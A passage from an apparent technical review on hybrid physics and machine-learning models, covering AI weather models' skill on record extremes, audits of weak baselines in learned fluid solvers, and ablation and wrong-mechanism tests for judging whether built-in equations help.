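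The size of the errors depends on which data set counts as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of comparing learned models with ERA5, and HRES with the starting states of its own forecasts. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, revisited the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both data sets. For records in ERA5, the root-mean-square errors two days ahead were:

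| Record and reference data | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, HRES starting states (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold, ERA5 (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold, HRES starting states (°C) | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind, ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, HRES starting states (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

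Zhang and colleagues' method corresponds to comparing a heat error of 0.87 °C for HRES with 1.42–1.48 °C for the learned models. The learned models have smaller errors on heat and cold when all the models are scored against ERA5, but HRES has smaller errors when all are scored against its own data, so the temperature results don't settle which kind of model is better. The wind results are stronger evidence for HRES, which had the smallest error against either data set.

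Zhang and colleagues had already compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on HRES's data, and HRES still performed better. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on that data, so unfamiliar reference data can't easily explain why it did worse than HRES.

### Does choosing records make the test unfair?

Van Velthoven and colleagues also object to the choice of cases. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 °C, and the record is 39. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 38. If the test includes only days that break the record, the temperature is always 40 and this ideal forecast is always 2 degrees too low. So forecasts that fall further below the truth for bigger records don't prove that a model can't extrapolate.

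This objection doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES predicts one possible outcome instead of the average. If it were equally likely to predict 36, 38 or 40 degrees whatever the actual outcome, its forecasts on record days would also be 2 degrees too low on average, and their root-mean-square error would be larger than if it had predicted the average. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as finer detail, better information about the extremes, or the choice of reference data.

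Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, because an ensemble can give a record a 30% chance even if its average forecast stays below the record. The Brier score measures such forecasts on all days, whether or not a record falls:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. A forecast of 30% receives a penalty of 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't, so both missed records and false alarms worsen the score.

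Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat records in 2022. Three days ahead, the learned ensembles' Brier scores were 21% and 24% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the learned ones. The learned ensembles also scored better when evaluated against weather stations, though by a smaller margin, and most of their advantage disappeared when they were evaluated against ERA5.

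Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles with a score that also counts how far the temperature or wind passed the record. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physical ensemble on heat two days ahead, and 34–41% better on cold. At ten days, their lead on heat shrank to 2–10%. On wind two days ahead, three scored 16–19% better and the fourth scored 29% worse.

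The learned ensembles' lead was even larger for the most extreme heat, but mainly because they produced fewer false alarms. The physical ensemble predicted about eight times as many of these events as occurred. Only 28 occurred, which is too few to show how well any model predicts such heat when it occurs.

### A simple hybrid in the same test

Wessel and colleagues also included a post-processed ensemble, in effect a simple parallel hybrid. Using ECMWF's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, they fitted a formula that corrects the physical ensemble's average and spread at each location. For example, if the forecasts for a valley are usually a degree too cold, the formula adds a degree.

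With this correction, only 9–16% of heat records were hotter than every forecast, about the same as for the learned ensembles. The correction improved the Brier score by 14% three days ahead, about two thirds of the gain from the weaker learned ensemble. However, the corrected ensemble predicted about 40% more records than occurred. A few fitted constants per location can therefore remove much of a physical model's disadvantage, probably because much of that disadvantage came from local biases and overconfidence rather than errors in the large-scale flow.

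Wessel and colleagues could not include NeuralGCM in their main comparison because it doesn't predict the temperature near the ground. They tested it separately on temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up, where local terrain and soil matter less.

### New to a place or new to the data

As with floods in river basins, a record in one place may be ordinary somewhere else. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. According to ERA5, rainfall averaged over an area 100 kilometres across reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, both predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

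Sun and colleagues call the Dubai storm a regional gray swan. It was new to Dubai, but the training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. A global gray swan would be stronger than any similar event in the data. A model can predict a regional gray swan by applying what it learned from other regions, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. To predict a global one, it has to extrapolate from weaker events.

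They changed GraphCast's training data to find out which of these it had done. They capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres per 12 hours, left Dubai's data unchanged, and fine-tuned the model. Its rainfall forecast for the Dubai storm fell to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well. GraphCast must therefore apply to Dubai what it learns about storms in other regions.

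The experiment is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. Capping the rain left the strong storms in the training data but with false rainfall values, which taught the model that even a very moist storm brings only 30 millimetres. A model that could extrapolate well from accurate data might also have learned this false rule.

An earlier experiment by the same group, published in 2025, avoided this problem by training versions of FourCastNet, another learned model, without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. These versions could not forecast category 5 cyclones. When the researchers removed the strong cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model could forecast category 5 cyclones in both oceans. This is good evidence that the model could apply what it learned in one ocean to the other but could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to the strongest ones, though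 the experiment covered only one model and one kind of storm.

Learned models can also underpredict extremes when their training data contains similar ones. Sun and colleagues picked five storms that each brought 90–100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast had trained on a similar storm with 126 millimetres, yet its five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at only 30–60 millimetres. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing. If a model predicts heavy rain slightly to one side of where it falls, the squared error penalises it twice, once for the rain it missed and once for the rain it put in the wrong place, so the model can reduce its expected error by predicting moderate rain over a wider area.

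Zhang and colleagues defined their records separately for each place and month, so for many of them the data probably included similar weather from another place or month. An unusually warm April day in Siberia, for example, may resemble an ordinary day in May or in a region further south. Forecasting such records well therefore doesn't show that a learned model could handle weather with no precedent anywhere. Poor forecasts of them may be due to smoothing.

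The distinction also helps to explain why NeuralGCM fails when seas are much warmer. A cool region that warms may come to resemble a region that is warm today, but if the hottest and most humid parts of the tropics warm further, no present-day region will match them. The network therefore has no examples of how clouds behave in those conditions.

### What forecasters use now

Learned models now lead in forecasting the tracks of tropical cyclones. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports the company HurriLab's comparison of forecasts for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. More than three days ahead, Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The European and American physical ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. In preliminary figures for the 2026 season,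 DeepMind's model has also been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use improved on ECMWF's physical ensemble, and the improvement was larger near cyclones than globally.

Weather centres are interested in hybrids but mostly run physical and learned models side by side. Ruggieri (2026), in *Meteo, l’intelligenza artificiale sta riscrivendo la meteorologia*, interviews Peter Dueben, who heads Earth system modelling at ECMWF and helped develop NeuralGCM. The article reports that learned models have overtaken physical ones in medium-range forecasting, and lists hybrid designs among the next steps.

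The US weather agency NOAA has run what it calls a hybrid ensemble since December 2025. It combines 31 forecasts from a physical model with 31 from a learned one, and NOAA reports that the combined set beats either one alone. But the two models run separately, so the result gives no evidence about models like NeuralGCM.

Other systems connect the two kinds of model more closely and reverse the roles they have in NeuralGCM. A learned model predicts the large-scale weather, and a physical model works out the local details. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a test on the July 2023 floods in North China, in which a detailed physical model of the region took the weather at its edges from Pangu-Weather instead of from an American physical model. This allowed useful forecasts of where 400 millimetres of rain would fall up to 8.5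 days ahead, instead of 3. The gain is striking, but it comes from a single event.

### Can hybrids share the credit for physics?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that hybrids could improve forecasts of extremes. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, told Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that such models would be the "best of both worlds". Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, reports that the team is building its own AI models to forecast extremes better, and that hybrids are one possible approach.

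HRES's results only weakly support this hope. HRES combines equations for the large-scale flow, tuned formulas for clouds and the ground surface, and very small grid boxes, and the comparison doesn't show which of these helped it forecast records. Heat near the ground depends strongly on sunshine, clouds and dry soil, and wind near the ground depends on turbulence. NeuralGCM keeps the large-scale equations but uses a neural network for clouds and turbulence. If HRES's advantage came from its formulas for small-scale processes, NeuralGCM would not share it.

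The cyclone forecasts, by contrast, cast doubt on the physical part of a hybrid. A hurricane's track depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which physical equations describe well, yet learned models now predict tracks better than physical models do. The equations may not be at fault, because errors in the starting state or in the formulas for clouds can also push a simulated storm off course. But forecasters can't assume that the large-scale flow is always the best part to leave to physics, and in the North China test a hybrid that left it to a learned model worked well.

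Physical equations may add little to forecasts a few days ahead if most record-breaking weather resembles weather from other places in the training data. They should matter more in climate projections, which include conditions absent from that data. NeuralGCM's results with much warmer seas suggest that the learned part of a hybrid can make it fail in such conditions, even if the solver is sound. This supports using climate models such as CLIMA, which keep explicit equations for clouds, though the learned parameters in those equations may also need to change in a warmer climate.

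## How can one tell whether the mechanism is doing any work?

The most direct test is to remove the mechanism, or replace it with a wrong one, and see whether predictions get worse. This is informative only if researchers design and tune the model without the mechanism just as carefully, which they often don't. The best evidence of this problem comes from a neighbouring field, machine learning for faster fluid simulations, where most articles that reported an advantage had compared the new method with a weak baseline.

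### An audit of fluid simulations

Conventional solvers calculate fluid flow on a grid, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do the same job faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked whether the speed comparisons were fair. They searched the publications of 258 researchers and the articles that cited two key papers, up to April 2023. They found 82 articles that compared a learned solver's speed or computing requirements with a conventional solver's, and 76 reported an advantage for the learned solver.

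To count as fair, a comparison had to follow two rules:

- **Equal accuracy or equal running time.** A conventional solver can run much faster on a coarser grid. If the network has an error of 1%, its competitor should be a solver set to give about 1% too, not the slow, very accurate one that produced the training data.
- **An efficient competitor.** The conventional method should be one that experts would choose for that equation.

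Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two may have done so, and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim passed articles when they were unsure. They also re-ran ten comparisons with stronger conventional solvers, which beat the learned solver in seven. In another case, a thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold when they used a more efficient method on a 7 × 7 grid instead of the original 64 × 64. One of the seven learned solvers that lost was a hybrid, an earlier fluid solver by Kochkov and colleagues with a network inside conventional equations. It was reported to be up to 80 times faster, but it was slightly slower than an efficient conventional method.

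McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. Of the 232 abstracts in a random sample that described positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. PINNs are slower than conventional solvers at this task, and only seven of 60 articles on PINNs for fluids reported their relative speed anywhere. Five of those seven mentioned it in the abstract. By contrast, 61 of the 76 articles that reported an advantage did so in the abstract, but McGreivy and Hakim had selected those 76 because they compared speeds, which weakens the contrast.

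The audit left out PINNs, weather and climate, and it covered speed rather than accuracy on real measurements, so it doesn't imply that 79% of claims about hybrids are wrong. But researchers who compare a hybrid with a data-driven model can also choose a weak competitor.

### Replies and later audits

Johannes Brandstetter, whose work was among the ten re-run comparisons, replied in the same journal. His *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024) acknowledged that fair comparison is difficult and called for stronger benchmark problems. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) also accepts the finding and suggests that researchers from outside fluid mechanics may not know which conventional methods are most efficient.

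Better benchmarks may not be enough, because which model performs best can depend on the benchmark chosen. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for two popular kinds of network. One kind outperformed the other on every task in one benchmark collection, on 43% of the tasks in a second and on 20% in a third.

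In a later audit, *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, Yang and Wang (2026) examined methods for deciding where to put material in a structure to make it as stiff as possible. They re-tested a learned method whose published timings implied a 134-fold speed-up. On their own computer, the speed-up was 79-fold. It fell to 19-fold against an efficient version of the same conventional algorithm, and to 3.5-fold when they stopped that algorithm as soon as its design was as good as the learned method's. They also examined 28 published speed claims. Using language models, they classed eight as lacking evidence of equal design quality; their own count was 11. Either count is a smaller share than in fluid simulation, but it concerns only the first of McGreivy and Hakim's rules.

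### Choosing a fair competitor

Many articles show that a hybrid outperforms its own mechanistic part. This is easy to achieve, because a flexible correction will improve almost any imperfect model. *Integrating Physics and Data-Driven Approaches* (2025) describes a hybrid that predicts a wind turbine's power with 28% less error than its physics equations alone. A purely data-driven model with the same inputs did about as well as the hybrid, so the improvement shows that the learned part works, but not whether the equations help.

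The data-driven competitor also needs as much tuning as the hybrid. *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (2026) predicts soil moisture a day ahead and compares a hybrid with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The scores are percentage reductions in error relative to assuming that tomorrow's soil will be as wet as today's:

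| | Hybrid | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Tuned | 9.4% | 8.4% |

The tuned hybrid leads the untuned random forest by 4.6 percentage points, but by only one point when the random forest is also tuned.

### Removing the mechanism

In an ablation, the modeller removes the mechanism and retrains the rest of the model. Retraining matters because the original network was trained with the equations in place, so deleting them from a finished hybrid would harm its predictions even if a network trained without them could predict just as well.

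Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained graph closures and working-point conditioning for a fast surrogate*, show how much an ablation can change the interpretation of a result. They predicted the width of an electron beam along a particle accelerator. Their hybrid had a penalty for violating an equation for the beam's width, and formulas, adjusted by networks, for the forces that the electrons exert on each other. At one setting of the machine, the average errors over five random starts were:

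| Model | Horizontal error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Hybrid with all the physics removed | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Data-driven model | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Data-driven model with the hybrid's output range | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The hybrid's horizontal error was a fifth lower than the data-driven model's, but removing the physics from the hybrid made no significant difference. The improvement came from the range of beam widths that each model could predict. The data-driven model had a fixed range and started training with a guess of about 0.76 millimetres, although the real beam was 0.03 to 0.35 millimetres wide. The hybrid took its range from the training data and started at 0.27 millimetres. When the data-driven model was given the hybrid's range, it had lower errors than the hybrid in both directions.

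The physics made no significant difference at any of the 16 machine settings Zhang and colleagues tried. They suggest several reasons. The simulated training data left out the sideways repulsion between electrons that the hybrid's equation included, and the forces the data did contain were weak. Late in training, the penalty was also about 100 times smaller than the error on the data. The same physics might help in parts of an accelerator where these forces are strong.

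The result of an ablation can also depend on the task, so a short forecast may not show what the physics contributes to a longer one. Shu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HybridOM*, removed parts of the physics from a hybrid ocean model. Without the equations for currents, the error in predicted currents was unchanged after 10 days but 15% higher after 50. Removing the equations for temperature and salt raised the error in those quantities by less than 1% after 10 days and by 5% after 50.

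*Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) reports a similar result for an atmospheric model, which still forecast with considerable skill when the researchers switched off either its physical or its learned half. The stable runs of up to 70 simulated years, however, used the full hybrid.

### Putting in a wrong mechanism

Removing equations also changes a model's size and structure, so a loss of accuracy doesn't prove that their scientific content mattered. A stricter test replaces the equations with a wrong mechanism of the same size and structure. The Nonsense river model was a test of this kind, and it still predicted well, which showed that a hybrid's accuracy tells us little about its mechanism.

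Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, applied the test to 15 networks that predict medical outcomes, such as cancer survival. In these networks, databases of biological pathways (groups of genes that work together) determine which connections are allowed. Caranzano and colleagues replaced the pathways with random groups but kept the number of connections the same, and ran each version 20 times. The random versions did significantly better in three cases, and the other 12 showed no significant difference.

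They conclude that the benefit of these designs probably comes from having few connections, which limits overfitting, rather than from the biology. The random networks were also about as good at picking out relevant genes. In one model, 20 of the 100 most important features in the random version had known links to tumours, compared with 21 in the version with real pathways. However, pathway lists only record which genes belong together, not how one affects another, so the result may not carry over to mass balances.

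### Varying the data

Learning curves show whether a mechanism's advantage depends on the amount of data. If a hybrid predicts better than a data-only model when both are trained on 5 runs, but worse when they are trained on 50, its equations are useful but slightly wrong, as the crossover calculations for linear models illustrate. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test by training on only 18 of the 57 measuring points along the accelerator. Even with this little data, the hybrid's horizontal error at the other points was no lower, at 8.2% compared with 8.0% without the physics.

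How the modeller splits the data matters as much as the amount. A random split often puts near-copies of the training cases in the test set, which favours a data-driven model and leaves little for the mechanism to add. The test should leave out whole regions, conditions or treatments, depending on how people will use the model. In the US river experiments, for example, the hybrid's lead over the LSTM was larger when the test left out whole regions than when it left out random groups of basins. In their biology review, Huang and colleagues ask for held-out data from a later time or another site, controls without the mechanism, and reports of how a model fails. They also ask for a check on calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

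Repeating the training from different random starts shows whether one model's lead over another is larger than chance would produce. The horizontal results in the first and third rows of the accelerator table differ by 1.1 percentage points. The standard error of that difference over five starts is about 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

However, repeated starts can't show whether the result holds for other systems. With equal output ranges, the data-driven model did better in both directions at the first machine setting. Over all 16 settings, its advantage remained only for the vertical width. For the horizontal width, it was significantly better at five settings and the hybrid at three.

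### Recovering a known answer

Simulated data allow a further test, because the modeller knows the true relationship and can check whether the learned part recovers it. *Inferring processes within dynamic forest models using hybrid modeling* (2025) simulated a forest in which tree growth depended on the environment through a quadratic curve. A hybrid model that replaced the growth formula with a neural network recovered the curve, while a mechanistic model that used a straight line for the same relationship could not.

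Checking the recovered curve or constant itself is important, because good predictions don't guarantee that it is correct. Huang, Wang and colleagues re-ran a network designed to learn a Green's function, which describes how a push at one point affects every other point. In their test problem, the effect of A on B must equal the effect of B on A. The network's test error was about one ten-millionth, yet the function it had learned broke this symmetry.

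Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since real data may come from a process that the hybrid's equations can't describe. A stricter test is to generate the data with a slightly different mechanism than the hybrid's and check how much the estimated constants change.

### Two proposed measures

Samadi and Schuppert propose two numbers to report alongside accuracy. Both require a set of plausible versions of the learned part, each with a probability, instead of a single best fit. For the bioreactor, one could get such a set by training 20 growth-rate networks from different random starts.

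The *structural violation rate* is the share of this probability assigned to versions that break a stated rule by more than a chosen tolerance. If the rule is that cells can't grow without sugar, and 2 of the 20 equally likely networks break it, the rate is 0.1. *Belief dispersion* is the variance of the unknown quantities across the versions. If three equally likely networks predict growth rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 per hour, the variance is about 0.007. Both measures are averages over the test cases.

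Samadi and Schuppert tried the measures on their simulated yes-or-no system, whose final module has 16 possible input combinations. For each combination, the model's probability p of "yes" is the share of "yes" labels in the training data, and the dispersion is the sum of p(1 − p) over all 16 combinations. A combination with 30 "yes" and 10 "no" labels adds 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. One that never appears gets p = 0.5 and adds 0.25, so the maximum dispersion is 4.

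Randomly flipping up to 45% of the training labels raised dispersion from 0 to 3.99 and lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.63. Models with higher dispersion also varied more in accuracy. Dispersion is a useful warning because it needs no labelled test data, but it can miss gaps in the training data. When four or six combinations were absent from training, the model in three of ten runs treated them as equivalent to combinations it had seen, so dispersion did not reveal the gap. In those runs, accuracy on the missing combinations averaged only 0.69.

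The violation rate depends heavily on the tolerance. The rule in this study was a limit on the share of training labels the model could get wrong, not a physical law. With 10% of labels flipped, the same models had a violation rate of 1.00 under a 5% limit, 0.40 under a 10% limit and 0.06 under a 20% limit. Their accuracy was 0.998 throughout.

This is one simulated system with an exactly known structure, so it is unclear how well the measures would work for a bioreactor or a river. A single network also has a dispersion of zero, however little data it was trained on. Neither measure shows whether the mechanism improves predictions. For example, the Nonsense river hybrid would have a violation rate of zero for the water balance. Like the entropy measure for river hybrids, these measures supplement the ablation and the wrong-mechanism test but can't replace them.

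### Deciding what to build into a bioreactor model

Suppose an engineer has 40 bioreactor runs at four starting sugar levels and wants to predict growth at higher levels. The engineer sets aside all the runs at the highest level for testing and compares three models:

- the hybrid, with both mass balances and a learned growth rate
- a tuned network without equations
- the same hybrid with a wrong sugar balance, in which sugar disappears at a constant rate however fast the cells grow

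The engineer first tests on simulated runs whether the hybrid can recover a known growth curve and yield, then trains each model on 5, 10, 20 and 30 runs, with ten random starts each time. If the estimated yield differs between random starts, the hybrid may still predict well, but the engineer shouldn't treat that estimate as a measurement.

| Result at the highest sugar level | Sensible response |
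|---|---|
| The hybrid beats the network, and the wrong balance removes its lead | Keep the balances |
| The hybrid leads with 5 runs, but its error levels off while the network's keeps falling | Loosen the equations, for example by adding a second nutrient or a learned correction |
| The right and wrong balances do equally well, and both beat the network | Look for a simpler model with the same structure, since the sugar balance isn't the cause |
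| All three do equally well | Let the growth rate depend on fewer inputs and repeat the test; if nothing changes, drop the balances |
| The hybrid is worst at every data size | Check the measurements and the training, then drop or replace the equations |

A hybrid's lead is evidence that the mechanism helps only if it is clearly larger than the variation between random starts and between test runs. The runs must also include conditions in which the mechanism affects the outcome. If every run ends while sugar is still plentiful, a wrong sugar balance won't make the predictions worse. Similarly, the hybrid's equation added nothing in the accelerator example because the relevant forces were missing from the data.

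The engineer can make this choice separately for each piece of knowledge. The tests might support keeping the mass balances, replacing the Monod formula with a learned growth rate, and dropping a doubtful formula for the effect of temperature.

### When lower accuracy is worth accepting

A slightly less accurate hybrid can still be the better choice if the engineer needs more than a forecast of cell density. To decide when to feed the cells, for example, the engineer needs to know how much sugar is left, which the hybrid estimates and the network may not. The irrigation study makes a similar case for its hybrid, which only slightly outperformed the random forest but has separate terms with a physical meaning. An internal estimate justifies the lost accuracy only if it is right, so the engineer should compare the predicted sugar with at least a few measurements. Such estimates also allow physical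 checks like those in HydroTuring.

Guarantees matter most when a computer uses the model to search for the best feeding plan. The search picks the plan with the highest predicted yield, even if the network has wrongly predicted growth without sugar. Average accuracy on past runs gives little protection, because the search favours plans whose yields the model overestimates. Building in the mass balances prevents the model from predicting more cells than the sugar allows under any plan.

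A modeller can check whether a network's design guarantees a physical rule without training the network, by giving it random weights. Zhang and colleagues did this for the rule that the electrons' mutual repulsion can't push the whole bunch sideways. With the correct design, the net force was less than a billionth of the total of the individual forces. When they changed one input so that the design no longer enforced the rule, the net force rose to about 4% of that total.

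The guarantee covers only the law the modeller built in, so the predicted growth rate can still be wrong. Huang, Wang and colleagues favour conventional solvers with proven error bounds for applications that need certified accuracy, but these solvers require a complete set of equations, which nobody has for living cells. If the engineer only wants to predict cell density in runs much like the earlier ones, a more accurate network is the better choice.
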